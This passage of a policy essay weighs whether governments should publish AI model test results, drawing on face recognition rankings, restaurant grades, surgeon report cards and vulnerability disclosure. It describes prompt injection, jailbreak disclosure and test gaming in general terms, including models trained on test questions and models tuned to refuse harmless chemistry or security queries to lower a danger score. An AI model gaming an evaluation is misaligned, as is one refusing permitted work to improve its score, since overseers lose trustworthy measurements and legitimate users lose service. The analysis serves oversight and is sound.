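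The framework itself is the hardest record to justify keeping secret. Exemption 1 applies only to classified information, and an official had reportedly described the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified some or all of the document later. Exemption 5 also fits poorly, because the framework was a finished policy that officials had discussed with outside companies, although the privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. The 2015 law protects threat information from companies, and rules written by officials do not appear to fall into that category.

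Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November, and none was known by early December. If the dispute reaches a judge, the government will have to justify each exemption. The judge can read the records privately and order the release of any part that isn't exempt.

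## Do published results make developers and testers answerable?

A published score puts market pressure on a developer only if four things happen:

1. The test gives valid results.
2. Buyers see the results and understand them.
3. Buyers choose different products because of them.
4. Developers respond by improving their products.

Face recognition has a long public record that can be used to check this sequence. Restaurant and hospital grades offer better evidence of cause and effect, because some places began publishing them on a known date while others did not.

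### Did rankings make face recognition more accurate?

Face recognition improved greatly in the 2010s. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) repeated an October 2013 test exactly, using algorithms developers submitted in June 2018. Each algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million people for the person in a new photograph.

| How the search failed | Lowest rate, October 2013 | Lowest rate, June 2018 |
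|---|---|---|
| The right person was not the top result | 4.1% (NEC) | 0.23% (Microsoft) |
| The right person was not in the top 20 | 2.9% (NEC) | 0.15% (Microsoft) |
| The right person did not reach a strict threshold* | 9.7% (NEC) | 1.6% (Yitu) |

*At this threshold, one in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery returns a false match.

The gains went well beyond the leaders. By 2018 at least 28 developers had an algorithm that beat the best one from 2013.

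Grother and colleagues credit neural networks, which replaced or joined the older methods during those five years. Their figures for 2010 to 2013 support this explanation. NEC cut its misses by less than 30% in that earlier period, and the other active developers cut theirs by about 10%. NIST tested vendors publicly in both periods, so public testing can't explain why progress sped up.

The rankings may still have helped the new methods spread. A vendor with an older algorithm could see which rivals had overtaken it and by how much. NIST's Patrick Grother told a trade magazine that a competitor's much better score "could inspire them to know that better performance is possible" (AFCEA, *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers*). This kind of pressure works on engineers even if no customer reads the rankings. Grother knows the developers and his account is plausible, but nobody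 has measured the effect. Measuring it would require a comparison group of similar vendors whose scores stayed private, and no such group exists because NIST publishes everyone's results.

Publication has not eliminated weak products. In 2018 error rates ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%, and Grother and colleagues wrote that some developers' algorithms "should not be deployed". The spread was still wide in the October 2026 figures for border photographs, where the median error rate was about 17 times the lowest. Some of the weaker entries may be prototypes that nobody sells, but if many are on sale, their makers are staying in business despite poor public scores.

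The leaders still compete. In July 2024 an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of people at the strict threshold, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), although NIST may have used different photographs from those behind the 1.6% figure of 2018. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the same track, including over 40% fewer errors than in 2025 when its software compared visa and border photographs. IDEMIA evidently thinks buyers care about such figures, since it advertises them.

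Comparisons over time also depend on the quality of the test. NIST (2021) corrected its results after finding that some test images were unsuitable, including profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the subject. The correction lowered the miss rates of all the algorithms. A reader who compared reports from before and after the correction would have seen an improvement that came from the change to the test rather than from developers' work.

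### What changed after the 2019 demographic study?

NIST's study of demographic differences is a better test of whether publication changes behaviour, because it exposed a fault that the main ranking had not rewarded anyone for fixing. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used photographs from four US government collections: police bookings, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the booking photographs had a record of race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

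False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters and that vendors could reduce the differences.

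Developers of 1:1 software could have learned this before the study, because NIST had been giving them data on demographic differences since 2017 in the hope that they would fix the problem. Grother and colleagues thought some might have done so, but noted that "a prime incentive" for developers in NIST's tests was to reduce false non-matches overall.

NIST ranks products by false non-matches at a fixed overall false match rate, so a product gains no places for having similar false match rates across demographic groups. Suppose that two groups supply equal numbers of impostor pairs. One product falsely matches one pair in 5,050 from the first group and one in 505,000 from the second, a hundredfold difference. Another falsely matches one pair in 10,000 from each group. Both products have an overall false match rate of one in 10,000. Developers had the demographic figures, but the ranking pushed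 them to work on false non-matches instead.

NIST said in 2019 that it planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates across demographic groups. It now does so in *FRTE Demographics*, which has a table listing each algorithm by name, the false match rates for its best and worst groups, and the ratio between them, with figures from March 2025. Buyers can use the table to look for a product that is accurate and has similar false match rates across groups.

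The industry first responded by pointing to the best performers. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, highlighted six suppliers whose search software had no detectable differences in false matches in its article *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. The article added that the best-known US government programmes already used some of the highest-performing technology. Biometric Update's *Idemia asserts top results for biometric performance across modalities in NIST tests* reported that by 2023 Idemia was advertising its software as the fairest of the 100 most accurate algorithms in the 1:1 test. But Idemia was already among the six suppliers in 2019, so its advertising does not show that the study made its software fairer.

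There is less evidence about what buyers did. Grother and colleagues advised organisations to find out how their algorithm behaves, preferably by testing it on their own images. Vendors' advertising suggests that they expect customers to ask about fairness, but it doesn't show that any agency changed supplier.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant inspections provide a cleaner test of the effect of publishing results. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to display the results. In November 1997 a television programme broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Under a new ordinance that took effect on 16 January 1998, inspectors issued each restaurant a grade card for its window. Cities within the county adopted the display requirement at different times, mostly within a year.

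Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a study published in 2003, used three sets of records from before and after the change: inspection scores, restaurants' sales tax payments and hospital admissions. They reported three effects:

- **Scores:** The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.
- **Revenue:** Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more than a B.
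- **Health:** Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

This looked like the complete sequence, in which published grades changed what customers bought and restaurants then improved their kitchens. The hospital data was used to examine why scores had risen. Restaurants might have become cleaner, or inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could hurt a business. Fewer sick customers would point to cleaner restaurants.

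Later research has weakened that part of the evidence. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They found that Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before the cards were introduced, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994. Using the original method, they also found nearly the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

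In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the difference was insignificant when they compared the county with its Southern California neighbours, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in those counties too. This is possible, but the health benefit remains unproven, because the outbreak explains the same pattern without a spillover and also explains why admissions began falling years before the cards.

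Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue. The revenue result is still good evidence that buyers respond to a simple grade at the moment of choice. Without the hospital result, however, it is harder to rule out that generous inspectors caused the higher scores. Inspectors' judgement is a weakness in such schemes. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, questioned how well grading works in practice. Ho and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that New York's inspectors varied too much for the grades to be reliable.

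AI scores can rise without a real improvement even when computers do the scoring and it does not become more lenient, as in NIST's tests of face recognition products. Developers may, for example, tune their products to a familiar test. An AI testing programme would need its own equivalent of the hospital records, meaning evidence from outside the test, such as how often a product fails in use or how many attacks on it succeed.

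Where people see a result also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that had received a warning became less likely to receive a second. NIST publishes its tables on its own website, where a specialist in a government purchasing office may find them, but a small firm choosing an AI model from a cloud provider's list probably won't see the scores unless the list includes them.

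AI buyers also differ from diners because the harm from a bad choice can fall on other people. A diner who ignores a C grade risks his own health. A company that buys an AI model has a similar interest in whether it answers correctly and resists hijacking, so published scores for those qualities could affect sales. But if the model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, the victims may not be customers. A buyer might even prefer a model with weaker safeguards because it refuses fewer requests. Pressure to reduce this kind of risk would have to come mainly from legislators, insurers, investors or the developer's own staff.

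### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Publishing scores can also lead people to improve them at the expense of those the scores are meant to protect. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon rates in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that a database does not record, so they can improve their published records by turning away patients who look likely to die.

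Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared trends in those two states with trends in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They used Medicare records for elderly patients, including about 1.77 million heart attack cases. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. By following all the heart attack patients, the researchers could see what happened to those who did not get surgery.

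They found that hospitals and surgeons did select their patients. Relative to other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became 4–5% less ill, measured by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier. Bypass operations increased, but only among less ill patients.

Sicker patients did worse under the report cards. Among those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, the report cards raised the rate of readmission with heart failure by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the rate of repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%. The harm remained large when Dranove and colleagues used only three nearby states for comparison, but the estimated increase in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant.

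The cards also had the benefit of making severely ill patients more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which probably had more skill with difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so they could not tell whether hospitals later improved enough to outweigh the harm.

Earlier studies that credited New York's report card with dramatic improvements in care looked only at patients who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the riskiest cases, the death rate among the patients they operate on will fall even if no surgeon becomes more skilled. The published measure could therefore improve while sicker patients fared worse.

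A face recognition company can't avoid difficult photographs, because NIST chooses them and runs the software itself. But developers of general AI models can enter only their best model in a voluntary test such as AITE, or a version tuned for the test. They could also lower a published danger score by making a model refuse almost every question about chemistry or computer security. Like the sickest heart patients, chemists and network defenders would then lose a useful service so that someone else's score could improve. A tester could discourage this by also publishing how often each model refuses harmless requests.

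Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality* (2012) reviewed research on public and private report cards. It concluded that public cards led to both better quality and the selection of patients to raise scores, while private cards led to neither.

This seems to conflict with the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made after confidential government tests in 2025. The difference may lie in what the testers reported. A surgeon can learn from a death rate that something is wrong, but not what to change. CAISI gave OpenAI a working attack on a particular product, so the company had an obvious fault to fix. Private reporting is therefore more promising for specific faults than for general grades, which give a developer little to act on unless others can see the grades too.

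### Can outsiders check the testers?

Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes, as the argument over Los Angeles restaurants shows. Ho and colleagues could repeat Jin and Leslie's analysis, though they were independent of them, because the method was in print and the state still had the hospital records. Their correction came 16 years after the original study. In that time, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the health finding in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Still, outsiders could not have made the correction if the study had gone only to the county health department.

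A report on AI testing that NIST completed but did not publish shows what people lose without that chance. The testing took place in October 2024 at a conference on machine learning and security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes its design but calls the government partner "undisclosed". Four developers volunteered AI products, whose abilities included making video from text and reasoning over documents. The organisers recruited testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round and divided them into two teams. The testers tried to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether NIST's guide to generative AI risks was useful for this work.

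WIRED later revealed the unpublished report. Several people familiar with the matter told the magazine that officials had withheld the findings to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the explanation depends on unnamed sources.

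In November 2025, NIST (2025) did publish a report on a related pilot from that period, whose red-teaming part supplied the testers for the conference exercise. The pilot enrolled 457 people in its online round, where they tried to make AI systems give harmful food advice, plan nonsensical trips or reveal the endings of films. The report's publication under the Trump administration is evidence against there having been a blanket ban on such work, but it does not explain why the conference report stayed private.

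If the report had been published, other companies could have learned from the weaknesses it described, and users of NIST's risk guide could have learned where the guide fell short. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for this kind of exercise in July 2025, and officials planning one could have built on the report. Voters could also have used it to judge their government, because they can hold officials responsible for ignoring a public agency's warning only if they know the warning exists.

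### The battery additive dispute

Publication exposes testers to pressure as well as scrutiny. The best-known case in NIST's history is from 1953, when the agency was called the National Bureau of Standards. It had tested AD-X2, a powder that the businessman Jess Ritchie sold as a way to restore worn-out lead-acid batteries, and had found no benefit. Ritchie had allies in Congress and customers who were satisfied with the powder. Sinclair Weeks, the new commerce secretary, forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign, and complained that the bureau had given too little weight to the judgement of the marketplace.

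Scientists protested so strongly that Weeks kept Astin on. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then reviewed the evidence and supported the bureau's conclusion that the additive had no merit.

The case counts against relying on market discipline alone. Many buyers were happy with a product that did nothing, because they had no untreated battery to compare with the treated one. They needed the bureau's test, which in turn had to be open to outside scientists who could assess and defend it. If the bureau had reported only to Secretary Weeks, he would have risked less by removing its director.

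CAISI, which still answers to a commerce secretary, could face similar pressure if it published a damaging report on a large American AI developer with employees, investors and allies in Congress. Its public reports since 2024 don't show how it would handle that pressure, because they have mainly covered Chinese companies, which have far fewer defenders in Washington.

### What one AI customer wanted to know

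Some buyers want to know how the government treats the models they use, even without seeing a score. One is Arthur Rothrock, a California litigator who runs Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds AI software for lawyers. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) gave evidence for Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the secret review framework.

Legion was using Claude Fable 5 when the government forced Anthropic to suspend it in June 2026. Rothrock found out while he had four large projects under way, and he was without the model for 18 days. If he had already launched a product that depended on Fable 5, he says, the suspension would have taken it offline. Lawyers use Legion's software to meet court deadlines, and some now ask whether the government could shut it off overnight, which he cannot tell them.

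Legion tunes its software to the behaviour of each model, so changing models sets development back by weeks. Before committing to a model, Rothrock wants to know whether the government has reviewed it, whether its developer takes part in the framework, and what could lead to another suspension. The answers would help him decide whether to move engineers from new products to backup systems. He writes that a business can plan around even strict rules if it can see them. He also worries that competitors may be among the roughly 100 organisations that reportedly get early access to models.

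Rothrock was not a party to the lawsuit and was not paid for his evidence, but he is hardly neutral, since Legion had sued the government over the suspension in June. He is also only one customer. Still, he explains specifically how information would change a purchase, which is the step in market discipline for which face recognition provides the least evidence. His main concern, though, is whether a model will remain available, and a developer could satisfy him without making its model safer. The government could answer most of his questions by publishing its rules and a list of reviewed models, without releasing test scores.

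## When is it dangerous to publish a test result?

Nobody could use the answers to Rothrock's questions to break into a computer or make a weapon, but some test findings could help with both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, into many kinds. Four of them apply to AI tests:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. In AI testing, the nearest equivalent is a working attack on a model's safeguards.
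- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Proof that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. News that a model can carry out a long cyberattack by itself could similarly encourage others to develop one that can.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. Attackers have countless options, so a list of the best ones saves them a search. A ranking of models by hacking skill could do this.
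- A signaling hazard comes from what a disclosure reveals about whoever makes it. Bostrom mainly has reputations in mind, but his definition also fits a government that shows, by publishing a finding, what its testers can detect.

Bostrom lists harms without weighing them against the benefits of information. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance is dangerous too. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

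Whether a finding is dangerous on balance depends on who can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that attackers gain little from knowledge they already have, could easily discover or could not apply. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Defenders gain if the finding alerts them to something new, a good defence exists, and they can spread that defence easily.

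Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. The research they considered could include code and trained models, which help an attacker far more than a score does, so their conclusion applies better to attack methods than to rankings.

### Sorting findings by what a reader could do

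A malicious person can already experiment with a released model, so the hazard of publication is only what a finding adds to that.

| Finding | What it adds for a malicious user | Does a repair end the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Almost nothing | There is nothing to repair |
| Score in one dangerous domain | Help in choosing a model | Partly: safeguards can block access to the skill but do not remove it |
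| Existence of an unrepaired weakness | A reason to search for it, and perhaps a hint of where | Yes, if the repair works and reaches every copy |
| Attack method or test items | Possibly a large part of what an attack needs | Often not: a method may work on other models, and test items may contain lasting knowledge |

An attacker would learn little from an overall score, such as CAISI's combined score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, that they couldn't learn by using the model for a day. So once a model is on sale, fear of misuse is a poor reason to withhold such a score.

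The risk of publishing a score in a single dangerous domain is harder to judge, partly because the score's value to an attacker varies by subject. An attack on a computer usually either works or fails, so a hacker can quickly find out whether a model is useful. Someone with no training in biology can't easily tell whether a model's advice is sound, so an official score would show them how far to trust it.

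British practice has been roughly consistent with this distinction. On 13 April 2026 UK AISI published hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview, including a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks, but it withheld its biology results from both joint reports in 2024. It has not said that the distinction was the reason.

Comparison with other models can make a domain score safer to publish. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a new coding model did no better than three similar open models on a set of chemistry and biology tests. Malicious readers could learn from this result that the new model offered little they could not already download. They could also learn which three models were at least as good, so even a reassuring result can be a slight attention hazard.

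Developers can't simply patch dangerous knowledge out of a model, but they can try to keep it out by removing it from the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that fine-tuning, which is further training by a user, might undo it. A domain score does, however, become less useful to attackers as stronger models appear.

Announcing that a weakness exists reveals less than describing it. In spring 2026, UK AISI disclosed that a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, had produced prohibited hacking content on every query tested (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). A determined attacker would probably have assumed that such a jailbreak existed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that researchers consistently find ways around frontier models' safeguards.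 An announcement that also identified the faulty component would be more dangerous because it would narrow the attacker's search.

Attack methods need the most protection, because people can copy them without understanding them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports how well AI systems resist jailbreaks. It gives an overall result for each system but pools more detailed results across systems. It withholds the attack prompts, templates and code from the public, but authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine them under controlled conditions.

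*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how much hazardous biomedical detail models reveal, divides its material similarly. The public part includes the scoring rules, the analysis code, results for each model and outlines of 24 scenarios. Placeholders replace the sensitive names, quantities and procedures. Readers can check how the test works and how the models did without seeing the dangerous content.

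### How software security handles unrepaired flaws

Software companies and security researchers have long dealt with findings that are dangerous to publish now but may be harmless later, usually through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher privately reports a flaw to the company responsible, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and then the researcher or a coordinator publishes the details.

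CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has arranged repairs to software flaws since 1988. It publishes each flaw after 45 days whether or not a repair exists, although it can change the date. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a shorter deadline would not help much because large organisations already find 45 days difficult to meet. Waiting until a repair was ready would not work either, because researchers who see no progress often publish a flaw themselves to force the company to act.

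Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. If the company repairs it in that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. The team still used the 90-day deadline in November 2026, when its public list included a flaw in Apple's macOS reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January.

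According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing*, a coordinator may publish a flaw early if attackers are already using it or the company does not respond. The coordinator may wait longer if a repair requires changing a technical standard that many products share.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after each private report, which company and product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. The announcements contain no technical details, and Willis (2025) called them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". They are meant to warn other companies that build the faulty component into their own products, because these companies often take a long time to pass repairs on to users. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) supports the pressure on vendors but raises a concern about needless panic.

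Secrecy also becomes less reliable the longer it lasts and the more people it involves. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide from American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies, warns that attackers may find the same flaw during a long embargo and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. It tells companies to avoid blanket nondisclosure agreements and to avoid fixing flaws silently, because customers are less likely to install unannounced fixes. The NSA, one of the agencies behind the guide, also helps run the US government's classified hacking tests.

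AI helps researchers and attackers find flaws faster, which favours shortening these deadlines, but it also gives companies more flaws to repair, so they may need longer. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that language models can work backwards from a repair to an attack within minutes. Releasing a repair may therefore effectively disclose the flaw, which makes the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing updates riskier than they used to be.

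### Applying the same process to AI safeguards

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI considered whether this process could work for AI in their joint post *From bugs to bypasses* (2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, both agencies broadly supported programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around a model's safeguards. They thought such programmes could encourage responsible disclosure and help keep safeguards effective after release.

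The agencies also said that a developer should first have good basic security and deal with known weaknesses. It should define what counts as a successful attack, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme does not make a model safe. They left open how public the programmes should be, and how developers should handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

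By August 2026, developers had adopted private reporting more readily than publication deadlines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic ran reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants needed the company's consent to disclose anything, even after the flaw was fixed. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to hacking was more open. It required no nondisclosure agreement, and participants could publish at a time coordinated with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want findings to be published in general terms, without the full prompts, after a limited embargo. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so both have direct experience of the problem but also an interest in the outcome.

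The analogy with software is weakest when a flaw has no complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the NCSC, describes one such flaw. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or a job application. An older attack on databases, SQL injection, looks similar, but programmers can stop it by making the database treat outside text only as data. A language model processes its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence when it predicts what comes next, so developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection.

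A 90-day deadline assumes that a repair is possible. Prompt injection may never be completely repaired, so publishing a working attack on day 90 could leave every user exposed, and waiting for a repair could mean never publishing. An agency can instead describe the general weakness and keep working examples private. A company that knows about the weakness can then follow David C's advice and stop an AI system that reads strangers' emails from using sensitive tools, which limits the damage even if an attack succeeds.

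Even a complete fix to an open-weight model cannot reach the copies people have already downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

Some AI weaknesses are much easier to repair than prompt injection. OpenAI, for example, fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Google has argued that repairing jailbreaks takes long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of them from only a few examples. A fixed publication deadline suits repairable weaknesses, so testers need to establish whether a weakness is repairable before they set one.

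### Secret questions and public scores

Test questions need to be kept secret even if they are of no use to attackers, because developers can train on them. Suppose a model answers 60% of a 200-question test correctly, and its developer then trains it on 50 of the questions. If it now gets all 50 right and still gets 60% of the other 150, its score rises to 70% (140 of 200), even though it is no better at new questions.

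The score on a test of dangerous knowledge can instead be too low. If the developer trained the same model to refuse the 50 known questions, it would answer only 90 in total. Its danger score would fall to 45%, but it would still answer 60% of new questions.

An agency can keep its test questions secret and still publish the score, as NIST did with its face tests and CAISI did with its biology tests of GLM-5.2. It needs a separate reason to withhold the score. A breakdown by question, for example, might reveal what the test contains, but the agency could then publish only the total.

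Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from judging whether they are any good. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, reduces this problem by dividing more than 24,000 prompts in each language between a public practice set and a private official set. Outsiders can see what kind of question the test uses, but developers can't memorise the official prompts.

### The case for secrecy and the reply to it

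Secrecy is easiest to defend before a model's release, and much of the justification disappears afterwards. Until then, attackers can't try the model, so they could learn things from a published result that they couldn't find out for themselves. Thieves would learn that the model was worth stealing, and rival developers would learn what was possible, perhaps while the model's developer was still strengthening its safeguards.

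Biological risks can justify withholding a test result for longer. Companies can often fix software within weeks and distribute the fix online, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. If there is no good defence, publishing a warning may help attackers more than defenders. The possible harm is also so large that even a small increase in its likelihood matters.

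Governments may also want to hide the thresholds they use. A developer that knew the score at which a model would face extra scrutiny could train the model to score just below it. A foreign government could learn which abilities American testers can measure and which they might miss. Armies similarly keep the locations of their land mines secret because they have little to learn from outsiders about where to put them, an example Shevlane and Dafoe take from the legal scholar Peter Swire. Testers have more to learn, since outside experts can find mistakes in their methods, but they may be able to consult those experts privately.

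The best reply is that secrecy also leaves defenders uninformed. Criminals can learn what a released model does by using it, while a hospital's IT staff probably have no time to experiment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much models help beginners with biology, makes this argument for publishing its own results, saying that concealing them would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back training, access controls and government policy. The study published combined results and left out any detail that could help someone cause harm.

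Cybersecurity agencies already depend on public knowledge of what AI can do. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC has told all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Organisations are more likely to spend money on preparing if they can see evidence for the warning, and an announcement confirming only that a test took place would not give them that evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that such an announcement avoids the security risks of publishing findings but gives outsiders no way to judge whether the developer fixed the problems.

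Officials who decide what to withhold may overestimate the danger. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders get their power mainly from access to secrets, so they naturally see publication as a threat. CAISI's publications were reportedly halted in June 2026, partly for fear of misuse. That fear could justify withholding attack methods or results for unreleased models, but hardly an overall score for a model already on sale.

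Confidential warnings are also more practical when fewer people need them. Millions of organisations run computer networks, and no government could warn them all in confidence. Far fewer people, such as health officials, laboratories and the developer, could act on a specific biological finding, so a private warning could reach many of them. The argument for publishing is therefore stronger for a hacking finding than for an equally alarming biological one.

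## Would developers still submit models if the results were published?

Governments mostly test unreleased frontier models with the developers' consent, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. Supporters of confidential reporting argue that publication would drive developers away and leave officials with no early warning. British ministers cite similar concerns. In January 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan answered a parliamentary question about which companies had given UK AISI early access to their latest models. He said the government does not give "a running commentary" on this because of "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that UK AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow.

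Being named in published results does not by itself keep companies out of face recognition testing. NIST names every participant and gives none of them a veto, yet its 1:1 table covered 451 developers in October 2026.

However, the table doesn't show which companies chose not to submit software. Amazon sold one of the best-known face recognition services to American police, but it did not submit the software for NIST's 2019 demographic study. The company said its product was a cloud service and so did not fit NIST's test. Developers of closed AI models could give the same reason.

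### Why a small vendor and a famous developer decide differently

A small face recognition company has a lot to gain from a good rank, because buyers who have never heard of it can find it in an official table. Entry is free, and a bad rank does little harm because the company has few customers to lose.

A famous AI developer already has buyers' attention and publishes its own benchmark scores, so it gains less from a good official score. A finding that its model is dangerous could lead to lawsuits, new laws or a forced suspension like the one Anthropic faced in June 2026.

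As an invented example, suppose the small vendor would gain 10 from a good result and lose 2 from a bad one. It should enter if its chance of a good result is above one in six. If the famous developer would gain 2 from a good result and lose 10 from a bad one, it should enter only if its chance is above five in six.

The famous developer may also benefit from the test itself, for example by learning of a flaw it can fix before criminals find it. If this benefit is worth 5, the developer should submit its model whenever its chance of a good result is above five in twelve. Publishing the results makes refusal more tempting, but developers can still have reason to submit if the test is useful enough.

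Frontier developers also give testers more than face recognition companies do, such as the internal rules that OpenAI showed UK AISI. This is a good reason to protect what developers submit, but a weaker reason to withhold their scores, since NIST protects companies' software and still publishes their results.

### Why silence can be costly

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why companies might disclose the quality of their products even if nobody forces them to. Suppose five developers have models of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its model's quality and can prove it, but cannot lie about it. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect.

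If every developer stays silent, buyers expect average quality, which is 3. The best developer can do better by publishing its 5. Buyers then know that the silent developers average only 2.5, so the developer with a 4 gains by publishing too, and so on down the list.

| Qualities still undisclosed | What buyers expect from a silent developer | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | The developer with a 5 |
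| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | The developer with a 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | The developer with a 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | The developer with a 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody, because silence now reveals the score |

When disclosure is voluntary, sellers with good results publish them, and buyers assume that those who stay silent did badly. All but the worst then have a reason to publish too. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for frontier models, an agency could let developers choose whether to publish, and nearly every score would still become public.

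Even moderate harm from disclosure stops the process early. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 0.8 points of quality, the developer with a 2 would lose 0.8 to gain 0.5, so it stays silent along with the developer with a 1. If the harm is 1.2 points, the developer with a 3 stays silent too. For frontier models, the harm may be greatest for the most capable developer, because its model is the most likely to alarm officials. That developer could then be the first to stay silent.

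Buyers also have to notice when a developer hasn't submitted a model and take that as a bad sign. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this kind of inference in a laboratory game. One player knew a number and could reveal it or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The first player tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, but the second guessed too high when the first said nothing, unless they had received repeated feedback on their guesses.

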